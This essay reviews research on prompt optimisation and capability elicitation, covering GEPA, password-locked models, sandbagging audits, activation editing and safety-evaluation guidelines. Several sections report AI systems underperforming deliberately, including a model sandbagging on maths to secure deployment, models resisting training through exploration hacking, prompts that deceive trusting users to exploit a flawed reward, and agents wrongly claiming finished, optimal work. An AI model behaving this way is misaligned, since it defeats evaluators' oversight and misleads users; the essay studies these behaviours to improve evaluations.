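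The gain in one of their examples is hard to classify. Asked for the radius of the smallest sphere that holds four spheres of radius 1, the model placed three on a plane with the fourth on top and answered 1 + √2. A GEPA prompt suggested considering regular polyhedra and stated that the distance from a tetrahedron's centre to its corners is √(3/8) times its edge length. With edges of length 2, that distance is 2 × √(3/8) = √6/2, and the model correctly answered 1 + √6/2. The prompt supplied the formula, but a model of this kind may well have known it already and failed to think of a tetrahedron. Asking the model for the ratio without that prompt would have settled whether it knew the formula.

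A stronger reflection model doesn't always write a better prompt. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) tested optimisers with weaker and stronger reflection models, using GPT-4o Mini as the target. The stronger model did better in 9 of 12 cases, but in one of the other three, it lowered Promptbreeder's score on Chinese exam mathematics from 46.6 to 36.3. *AT-AT* (2026), which rewrites the descriptions of an agent's tools, normally uses Claude Opus 4.7 for reflection. With GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 instead, it still produced a significant gain on telecom support tasks, but scores on airline tasks fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

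Some skills are also hard to pass on in writing. In Lesort and colleagues' chess study, GEPA produced only small gains, even though the reflection model was much better at the puzzles than any target model and the feedback could include the correct move. A general rule such as looking at checks and captures first is easy to write down, but the target must still calculate what happens after each move.

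### Moving a prompt to another model

Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the same prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B. The model's average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points when GEPA developed the prompts with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

| Benchmark | Gain from Qwen3 8B's prompts (points) | Gain from GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.7 | 31.0 |
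| PUPA | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| HoVer | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| AIME | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| IFBench | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1.1 | 5.9 |

Qwen3 8B wrote these prompts and is generally weaker than GPT-4.1 Mini, so they probably added little to that model's knowledge of the world, apart from any facts that came from the training tasks. They could still supply information about the job.

Just over half of the total gain comes from HotpotQA, whose seed prompt was uninformative. Much less of the gain carried over in mathematics, though the AIME test is too small to be strong evidence of this.

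A prompt can transfer between models because it supplies general task knowledge or because it draws out a latent skill that the models share, and a successful transfer doesn't show which. For example, the information that a first search has taken place helps every model that lacks it. Advice to work step by step would draw out a latent skill, because it helps every model that can reason in steps but doesn't do so by default.

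A failed transfer is no easier to interpret. The prompt may have depended on a quirk of the first model, or the second model may already behave as the prompt specifies or be unable to follow it.

Evidence from other studies is mixed:

| Study | Prompts developed with | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* | Qwen3-8B | Most of the prompts also helped Gemma-4, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode |
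| *No Loss, No Gain* | DeepSeek-V3 | Usually smaller gains on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, with a few losses |
| *APO-DD* | Qwen3.5-9B | Some prompts did worse than the seed on Gemma-4-12B |
| *Prompting Policies* | A "Flash" model | A stronger "Pro" model rose from 72.5 to 80 percent on one task |

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) concludes that its prompts describe the structure of the task rather than tricks specific to one agent. That is plausible, but only removing parts of the prompts could show which lines produced the improvement. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) used five reasoning tasks and found the largest gains on the model used in the search. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for separating interwoven conversations in a group chat.

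The task in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) was to close a series of brackets in the right order, which a model can do by following a simple written procedure. With the optimised instructions, the Flash model reached 91 percent and the stronger Pro model only 80 percent. The procedure evidently helped both, but its wording suited the model it was written for. A prompt written for one model can therefore give a useful lower bound on another model's ability, but a poor estimate of its maximum.

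Transfer may be uneven partly because models with similar answers depend on different parts of their input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the input for yes-or-no questions and measured how the confidence of 11 models changed. For a typical pair, one model's original confidence explained 72 percent of the variation in the other's. The changes in confidence after a sentence was removed were less closely related, with one model's changes explaining only 45 percent of the variation in the other's. The experiment did not test optimised prompts, but the same difference could make a line in a prompt essential to one model and useless to another.

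### Is the reasoning "local" to one model?

In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) argue that optimised prompts often contain "local" logic, rules of reasoning that suit one model and fail on others. They ran a simplified version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 on GPQA science questions and on algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They then gave the resulting prompts to three other models.

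The percentages that Pandey and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 items. The table converts the scores to numbers of items solved. The hand-written prompt is the more detailed of the two they wrote, and it asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Target model | Algebra: first GEPA prompt | Algebra: final GEPA prompt | Algebra: hand-written | GPQA: first GEPA prompt | GPQA: final GEPA prompt | GPQA: hand-written |
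|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 36 | 35 | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 22 | 17 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 32 | 33 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Pandey and colleagues stress that the hand-written prompt beat GEPA's final prompt for GLM 5 on algebra and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tests. Each difference is a single item. Between the first and the final GEPA prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini each gained five items across the two tests. GLM 5 gained two, but it had room for only three more on algebra. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained none and is the only model that fits the "local" explanation well.

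I don't think these results show that the prompts are specific to DeepSeek-V3.2. With 36 items, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, so the study could easily miss a moderate transfer effect, and DeepSeek-V3.2's own gain could be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues call the work preliminary. Lesort and colleagues' chess study is better evidence that some prompts are model-specific, because it had far more test items and repeated each evaluation.

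The prompts' content also suggests more than one source of improvement. During the search, the prompts roughly doubled in length and gained Eisenstein's criterion (a test of whether a polynomial can be factored), a method for counting loops in quantum field theory, and warnings about Lean's format. The format warnings should help any model that makes the same mistakes. The mathematical advice could draw out knowledge a model already has or supply new information, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

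The largest effect in the study came from prompts the researchers wrote themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 algebra problems with their simple prompt and 19 with their detailed one, which listed useful proof commands and explained how to load Lean's libraries. A person who knows Lean can evidently supply much of the missing information without a prompt search.

### Exploits written in plain English

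An optimiser also adds bad advice if the scorer rewards it. One research team tested this by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded the model for following it. The second rewarded the model for agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice in the past. The third asked for chains of linked words and a critique of each link, but the grader read the critique, so the model could score higher by hiding flaws.

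Most GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation also described the exploit in plain English. The prompt for the second task instructed the model to check its memory of the user, decide whether the user was a sceptic or a believer, and debunk or confirm the user's suspicion accordingly. The team also used reinforcement learning to train models that exploited the rewards at similar rates, but the exploit appeared less consistently in those models' written reasoning. The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because the team chose tasks that a model can exploit without reasoning about it in writing.

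The team then had another language model delete only the lines that described the exploit. Exploitation generally fell, and performance on the intended task generally improved. Since the weights hadn't changed, the deleted lines must have caused much of the bad behaviour. The model could already tell a trusting user from a sceptical one, but the prompt had included instructions to use that ability to decide whom to mislead. The remaining lines included useful advice about finding and presenting answers, so the prompt had combined a real improvement with a false one.

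In a few prompts, deletion did not completely remove the exploit, because leftover lines that looked harmless still led to some exploitation. A prompt may also omit an exploit that the target model already uses. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the critique even with the seed prompt, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to omit it. The search revealed the exploit only after the team asked for criticism more forcefully in the task itself. On two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning reached higher rewards than any prompt, so a readable prompt may not contain every strategy that training would teach.

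## Abilities that prompts hide or fail to reach

A low score is clear evidence of failed elicitation only if researchers already know that the model can do the task. To create such cases, some researchers have made a working prompt worse, and others have trained a model to hide a skill it has.

### GEPA in reverse

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward so that the search favoured prompts that lowered the score. The search could add irrelevant information, but each prompt still had to describe the task correctly and contain everything needed to solve it. They targeted GPT-5 Mini, and both the search and the test used AIME problems from the same years as in the main experiments.

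The clean prompt asked for an answer and gave a format for the last line, with "final answer" in angle brackets as a placeholder for the number. GEPA's version gave the same instructions, mixed with remarks that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the world's longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's share of correct attempts fell from 76 to 10 percent, with most of its responses ending in the placeholder instead of a number.

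The weights did not change, so an evaluator who had only the second prompt would have underestimated the model by at least 66 points. The 76 percent may also be too low, since it comes from a single prompt. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts cause such losses, because the search was looking for harmful text. But it shows that an accurate, complete prompt can still hide most of an ability, so checking the wording is not enough to establish that a low score reflects what the model can do.

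Anyone who read these responses would have spotted the problem, and GEPA's reflection model presumably would too in a normal search. The cause is much harder to find when the wrong answers are plausible.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that show a skill only if the prompt contains a particular string. Without the string, these password-locked models perform like a much weaker model.

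Exhibiting a capability is different from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

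To lock a model, the researchers collect answers to a set of problems x from a strong model and a weak one, then train the strong model to imitate both:

training data = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

The score with the password proves that the ability is present. Researchers can then try to recover it without the password and calculate how much of the gap a method closes:

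share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of code and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often scored well below its own level with the password.

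Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, was less reliable. It recovered most of the skill in programming and code criticism but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was almost never right. Locked models that produced random text learned nothing, because they gave no correct answers to reinforce.

### How far prompting gets

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their locked models resist clever prompts, and they advise against using these models to judge prompting. Results from later studies of other locked models conflict on how well prompts recover the hidden abilities.

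In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI and its partners had one team try to identify which of five models another team had prepared to sandbag, meaning to conceal what they can do. Two of the five were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, locked to imitate a model with 8 billion parameters. The investigators tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, along with methods such as reading transcripts. Prompting helped one of the locked models, Cedar, less than it helped some harmless ones. The investigators wrongly concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, and they classified one of the five models correctly.

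Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration raised both locked models above their scores with the password. The second model, Oak, gained 35 points on hacking tasks, while the password added only 13, so the demonstration must have done more than undo the lock. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation, which adds some selection noise. A harmless model gained 10 points on expert science questions from the same fine-tuning, so a gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

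*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on locked models. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both elicit hidden abilities but steering could not, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

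*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, locked so that it would not report security flaws that a smaller model tends to miss. The test had 51 of these flaws.

| Method | Locked model: flaws found (%) | Original model: flaws found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.7 | 71.2 |
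| One worked example | 13.7 | 81.0 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 3.3 | 75.2 |
| Ten rounds of questions from a smaller model | 39.2 | 76.5 |
| Brief training on unrelated chat | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Brief training on chat in pirate-style English | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Two training steps on a smaller model's answers | 61.4 | 23.5 |

If the original model's 71.2 percent is the ceiling, ten rounds of questions closed about 55 percent of the gap and the last method closed about 86 percent. The last method can't have taught the skill, because the same two steps cut the original model's score by two thirds, so it evidently removed the lock faster than it damaged the ability.

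Of the methods in these studies, the ten rounds of questions most resemble an iterated prompt search. Part of the gain may come from having more chances to guess, since the smaller model's score rose from 7.8 to 19.6 percent under the same questioning. Unlike GEPA, the questioner apparently had no scores to learn from.

Prompting did better still in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which used two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. A prefill is an opening that the tester writes for the model's answer, like the opening sentences that changed PaLM 2-L's arithmetic score.

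| Method | Mistral base (%) | Mistral instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 |

This reverses the usual ranking, but the fine-tuning was probably weak. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU's general exam questions, while the original locks covered questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on subjects outside the lock worked poorly. They had also needed a few hundred demonstrations for multiple-choice questions, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues mention only four and sixteen demonstrations in their main results.

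The ranking also changes from model to model when a prompt, rather than training, makes the model underperform. On MMLU questions, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B to 73.0 percent, above the 63.6 percent from full fine-tuning. For Mistral-24B, the examples lowered the score from about 24 to 16 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 68 percent. An evaluator who tries only worked examples or only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

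### Editing the model's internal activity

A third approach changes neither the prompt nor the weights. As a model processes text, each layer represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h. Le and colleagues compare the average state when the model answers honestly with the average when it underperforms. The difference gives a direction v, of length 1, and they replace the part of the state that lies along it:

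h′ = h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here t* is the typical value along v in honest answers. This method, called reference-grafting, is applied at a few layers chosen by a search.

In one small Qwen model, the value along v was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value had moved roughly 60 percent of the way, to about +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26 percent of the gap. A push that stops short of the threshold has almost no effect, which helps explain why earlier steering failed.

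Across eleven locked models, reference-grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap on multiple-choice questions. It recovered 99 and 94 percent on two of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, and 44 percent on a third. It failed on circuit-broken models, whose extra training scrambles their internal activity when they attempt the locked task without the password.

The honest states for the locked models came from runs with the password, which an outside evaluator wouldn't have. The evaluator could use other honest answers instead, and two to five pairs are enough, but someone must first get the model to produce those answers. The results are good evidence that the ability is intact and easy to reach through the model's internals, but weaker evidence that an evaluator could reach it unaided.

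Niyigaba and colleagues worked without the password. They recorded which attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, vary together in honest and in underperforming answers. They then trained small adjustments to the heads whose links had weakened most. This raised the two locked Mistral models to 52.3 and 51.6 percent, about the same as prompting.

All such edits require access to the weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with that access can already elicit hidden abilities by fine-tuning. People who can only send prompts can neither edit the weights nor fine-tune the model.

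### Why a prompt search may miss a lock

No published experiment appears to have run GEPA or a similar optimiser on a password-locked model. The following is an inference from how the search works and how locks behave.

GEPA relies on failures that show how to fix them, but a locked model's errors suggest the wrong fix. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the smaller model it imitated, and the investigators found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. If Cedar miscounts a list of musical instruments, a reflection model will probably write advice about counting, which will not unlock the model.

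The scores also don't show whether the search is getting closer, because a prompt with half the password scores the same as one with none of it. The threshold that Le and colleagues found suggests that a prompt could even move the model's internal state part of the way without changing a single answer. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with a model that never succeeds.

A search would then have to find the password by accident. If each rewrite had a one in a thousand chance of finding it, 90 rewrites, the most in any of the original runs on Qwen3 8B, would succeed about 9 percent of the time. For some passwords the chance is far lower. Cedar's password was a string of reserved symbols that were absent from the original model's training data, and no reflection model would write them. Oak's password was the indentation of its tool descriptions, two spaces instead of the usual four,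 and GEPA normally edits only the instructions, which don't include those descriptions.

But ordinary prompts can partly unlock many locked models. One worked example raised the success rate of Finke and colleagues' locked model from almost zero to 13.7 percent. If GEPA put such an example in a prompt, the model would solve at least one task in a minibatch of three about 36 percent of the time, and the new prompt would then usually beat its parent. The search could build on those successes. GEPA often copies training cases into its prompts, so it might find an example that works quite quickly. The inference is therefore strong only for locks that ordinary prompts barely affect.

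It also assumes that the traces contain no sign of the hidden ability. Finke and colleagues trained another model to resist both prompting and brief fine-tuning, but its private reasoning still named the flaws about as often as the original model's did. A reflection model with access to that reasoning would have ample evidence of the ability, even if no prompt rewrite got the target model to give the answer.

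### Artificial locks and real underperformance

Most of the elicitation failures in earlier sections differ from those of password-locked models. Nobody had trained PaLM 2-L to fail at arithmetic, and several opening sentences each brought out part of its ability, so a search could move from one to a better one. A prompt optimiser that can't unlock a password-locked model may still work well on ordinary under-elicitation, and results on locked models provide little evidence of how often it succeeds in ordinary cases.

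Locks are meant to imitate deliberate underperformance, whether by a developer who wants to pass a safety test or by a model with its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues list ways in which locks may differ from the real thing. A lock can be a simple rule about one string, while real concealment could depend on context in complicated ways. The hidden skill may also be unusually easy to recover in their models, because the researchers had just trained them to show it with the password. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch, since its reasoning could reveal the underperformance, or harder, if it adapts to the evaluator's methods.

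In an experiment closer to the natural case, described in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) instructed Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems. A developer's note in the files it read for the task stated that the model would not be deployed if it scored too well. Mistral Large then underperformed, although nobody had told or trained it to. The researchers added random noise to its weights at many strengths, and the best result was 1.5 times the original score. When the note instead stated that a poor score would prevent deployment, the best noisy version scored only 1.08 times as high as the model without noise.

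Both conditions kept the best of many noisy versions, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though each figure is a single measurement. Noise also raised the scores of their two password-locked models several-fold, but it did little for the locked models in the three 2026 studies above. In the Mistral Large case, the obvious remedy for a prompt search would be to tell the model to ignore the note, if the trace shown to the reflection model included it. There would be no such remedy if a model underperformed because it recognised the test itself.

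Training can also fail to bring out an ability. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), models trained to underperform kept their scores low by avoiding the successful attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the ability, but such examples may be hard to get if the model can do something that no person or trusted model can demonstrate.

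## Prompt optimisation in safety evaluations and products

Unlike researchers who lock a model themselves, safety evaluators don't know what score a good prompt should reach, so they depend on rules about which failures to fix and when to stop. Product teams face much the same task, and software companies now sell tools that automate it.

### METR's guidelines

In March 2024, more than a year before GEPA, METR published example guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities. The goal is a test score that reflects what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator doing all of that work. Such work could come from users of a released model, who may try many prompts, or from a thief or an employee of the developer, who could fine-tune it. Trying to raise the score also makes it harder for a developer to get away with training the model to fail the particular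 tasks in the evaluation.

The evaluator first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best agent program available. The evaluator then repeatedly runs the model on a development suite of tasks, reads the failed attempts, and sorts them by how easily they could be fixed.

| Failure | Meaning | Examples | If it appears in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to ability, with a fix that works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
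| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | Easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it if the evaluator already tried to fix it in development |

The loop ends when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it can also end once the evaluator has dealt with the five most important ones. The evaluator then runs the agent on a separate test suite.

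These rules allow a test to be scored differently from an optimiser's held-out test. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks and fails another 15 for spurious reasons. A prompt optimiser's held-out score would be 40. Under METR's rules, the evaluator may count all 15 as successes and report 55, which assumes that the model would have solved all of them without the obstacle. That is probably too generous, and 55 is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability. Fixing the obstacles and rerunning the 15 tasks gives a better estimate. In a safety evaluation, overestimating ability is less dangerous than underestimating it, but it could lead a developer to add safeguards that the model doesn't need.

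METR also distinguishes two kinds of failure caused by missing knowledge. A failure is spurious if one passage in the prompt could supply the missing facts for every task, such as today's date or how the tools work, and real if each task needs its own facts. By this rule, much of GEPA's gain on HotpotQA came from fixing a spurious failure, since the seed prompt had left out how the agent worked. The answer key in Lumer and colleagues' research agent supplied facts specific to each task, so an evaluator following METR would have no reason to credit the model with any gain that came from the key.

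Sorting failures gives the evaluator a lot of discretion. To limit it, METR suggests that an attentive person with no specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure caused by the model's habits, and that the same mistake should recur in the same direction. Some cases are still unclear. Without GEPA's prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of tokens on 12 mathematics problems that it solved with the prompt. These failures were spurious if the model had picked a method that was plainly too long for the limit, but trade-offs if it had been checking its work too carefully. The responses were empty, so nobody can tell which. METR had not run a full evaluation by these rules or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected, and it calls the recommendations informed guesses.

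### AISI's protocol and the automatic loop

AISI's protocol is a checklist for elicitation experiments, which its teams use in work on cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Researchers must set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also check whether the test tasks differ from the development tasks and whether information has leaked between the two. They then work on the prompts, fixing glaring failures, making sure the agent uses its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that could help.

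AISI's researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. This also helps readers correct for selection noise, which they can't do if they see only the best of five prompts. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing, so two teams could follow the checklist and get different scores from the same model.

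| | METR | AISI | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who diagnoses the failures | A person reading transcripts | Researchers | A reflection model reading traces |
| What can change | Weights, prompts, tools and agent program | Prompts, tools, agent program and number of attempts | Usually prompts only |
| When the work stops | After the main types of failure, by the rule above | After researchers have exhausted useful techniques | When the budget runs out |
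| Protection against overfitting | Separate test suite and a list of warning signs | Baseline, pilot study and checks for leaks | Validation set, then a held-out test |

GEPA keeps any wording that scores better, whether or not the same fix would help on other tasks. METR's evaluator has to consider whether each fix would generalise, which is an advantage over the automatic loop. But an optimiser records every candidate and its score, so a reader can estimate how much of the gain came from luck. People who edit prompts by hand rarely keep such a record.

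One of METR's warning signs is a development score far above the test score, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two suites. In that case, METR suggests running a version of the agent that is less fitted to the development tasks, to see whether the fitting has lowered the test score. GEPA makes this easy because it saves its earlier candidates. Another warning sign is wide variation in the agent's score on a single task, for example 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six attempts. GEPA normally runs each candidate only once per validation task, so it would miss this variation.

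METR's evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team later tries to prove them wrong. An automatic optimiser could do part of this work cheaply. GEPA's runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for six benchmarks, though long agent tasks would cost much more.

### What developers promise and publish

Many AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation as one of these elements, meaning that companies intend to run evaluations in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also says that a valid assessment requires proper elicitation and consistent testing protocols across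 models.

Statements like these set a goal but leave the method open, so a company could try to meet the goal with an afternoon of editing prompts or with thousands of automated rollouts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17 percent, and a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored only 39 percent.

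Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so a company with a low score may still elicit its models thoroughly. The wording matters because laws have begun to refer to these documents. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework promises full elicitation but sets no minimum effort, it would be hard to show that trying only one prompt broke the promise.

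Developers report the results in system cards and similar documents when they release a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight public release documents, along with the related frameworks, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The weaker documents give conclusions without enough information about how the company elicited the model's abilities, which version it tested or how it reached its decision. None of these reviews shows which companies use automatic prompt optimisation in their safety tests. A reader would need at least the final prompt, the optimiser, the reflection model, the number of candidate prompts and the division of tasks to judge how thoroughly a company had searched for effective prompts before it reported a low score.

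### Agents that stop too early

Better instructions can also change how long an agent keeps working. A research team reported in June 2026 that agents were heavily under-elicited on tasks where they had to improve something step by step. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, was in effect a prompt optimiser. It had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge would score highly. It could send the judge batches of poems for scoring, up to a fixed total number of poems.

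The researchers separate two causes of a poor result. Efficiency is how much the agent improves for each scored poem it uses, and propensity is how much of the budget it uses before it stops:

total improvement = average improvement per scored poem × number of scored poems used

An agent that learns quickly but stops after a tenth of its budget can get the same final score as one that learns slowly and uses its whole budget, even though the two need different remedies. With larger budgets, the agents used more scored poems but a smaller share of those available.

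The team first added short notes to the agent's instructions. One said that the task was learnable and that some prompt would score close to the maximum, around 9 on the judge's scale. The other gave general advice, such as comparing good and bad examples and testing quite different ideas. The first note alone raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale, with a budget of 1,000 scored poems. The agents did not use more of their budget with the notes, but they used it more efficiently, apparently because they thought more about each result.

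Making the agents continue for longer was harder.

| Change to the agent program | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent to work harder each time it submits | In 13 of 15 runs it declared that it had run out of ideas, usually with over half the budget left |
| Unlock the final evaluation only after 95 percent of the budget is gone | It used up the budget on large batches that retested old prompts |
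| Replace the agent at each submission with a fresh copy that gets a summary | High scores and more of the budget used |
| Shorten the agent's working record often | High scores and more of the budget used |

The notes and the fresh copies together roughly doubled the score at every budget. The agents' claims to have finished were unreliable. One run ended with the agent calling its prompt optimal at an average of 4.1 points, although the researchers estimated in their note that about 9 was achievable.

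The more effective note contains a fact about the task, although the researchers describe the notes as generic. An agent told that a score of 9 is possible has good reason to abandon a prompt that scores 4, but an evaluator facing a new problem usually doesn't know what score is achievable. Part of the gain therefore comes from added knowledge. The fresh copies are better evidence of latent ability because they supplied no outside information. The study covers one kind of task with five hidden judges, so the doubling may not carry over to programming or hacking.

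GEPA might find a note like the first one if its feedback included the best achievable score. But it couldn't introduce fresh copies of the agent, so an evaluator who optimised only the prompt would miss the part of the gain that came from those copies.

### Microsoft's agent optimiser

The main commercial example is the agent optimiser in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents. Microsoft (2026) announced it on 3 June as a private preview, with a public preview to follow. In August, Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) still advised against using it in production, and in November InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported that the optimiser was still in preview.

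Microsoft's Foundry Agent Optimizer can rewrite an agent's instructions, skill documents and tool descriptions, and can also try other models. According to The AI Wire's *Microsoft's Foundry Agent Optimizer reads failure traces to tune agent configuration* (2026), the optimiser builds on methods such as GEPA and uses the same small-batch test and Pareto frontier. A stronger model does the reflection, and a person approves one of the leading candidates.

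Microsoft tested the tool on six agents that used GPT-4o Mini. All six improved, by 6.7 to 17.5 points, with the largest gain on a tax assistant graded by a language model. Each result comes from a single run on a small dataset, and Microsoft treats the sizes of the gains as only a rough indication. The improvement across all six agents is some evidence that the tool helps, but GPT-4o Mini is an old and small model by 2026 standards.

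Microsoft's June documentation described a riskier procedure than the one in the GEPA experiments. The optimiser scored the original agent and every candidate on the same dataset, then recommended the candidate with the highest average. The documentation described gains below 0.03 as noise and gains of 0.03 to 0.10 as worth deploying. Microsoft's instructions from the same month listed a default of four candidates and running times for datasets of 3 to 10 tasks.

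A fixed threshold can't work for every dataset size. The table shows the earlier selection-noise calculation for the best of four useless candidates. It uses the spread of task-by-task differences (σ) from two earlier experiments: 0.18 from the HotpotQA run with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.32 from Lumer and colleagues' research agent.

| Tasks in the dataset | Gain from luck, σ = 0.18 | Gain from luck, σ = 0.32 |
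|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With ten tasks, at least one of four useless rewrites would usually score well enough by luck to count as worth deploying under Microsoft's guide. The spread will differ between agents, but a developer would probably need 40 to 120 tasks to bring the expected gain from luck down to the 0.03 threshold. The sample output in the June documentation also recommends a candidate that raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowered the share of checks passed from 83 to 80 percent.

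A later workflow from Microsoft fixes much of this. The optimiser has separate training and validation sets, and a third set that it never uses determines whether the new version can be released. All requests from one incident stay in the same set, so that nearly identical cases don't appear in both training and testing. The scorer's business rules stay outside the text that the optimiser can edit. A new version that passes runs alongside the old one, receiving 5 percent of new sessions at first and then 25 percent. Microsoft also advises adding fresh cases to the release set, because repeatedly choosing candidates against a fixed set gradually leads to overfitting.

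The workflow's example is an agent that handles refunds. If a refund request times out, the agent should check whether it went through before resending it. Testing this safely requires a simulated payment system, because every rollout would otherwise send real requests. The June documentation includes a warning to developers about this.

Other vendors are less strict about the final test. Comet, which sells tools for testing language-model applications, recommends using 70 to 80 percent of the data for training and the rest for validation, and lists a held-out test set as optional. A developer who skips the test set can judge the optimised prompt only by its validation score.

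### Vendor claims and measured results

Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* reports that switching to a stronger reflection model improved results across several kinds of agent more than any other single change did, but it gives no figures. In the earlier published comparison with GPT-4o Mini, a stronger reflection model usually helped, but not always.

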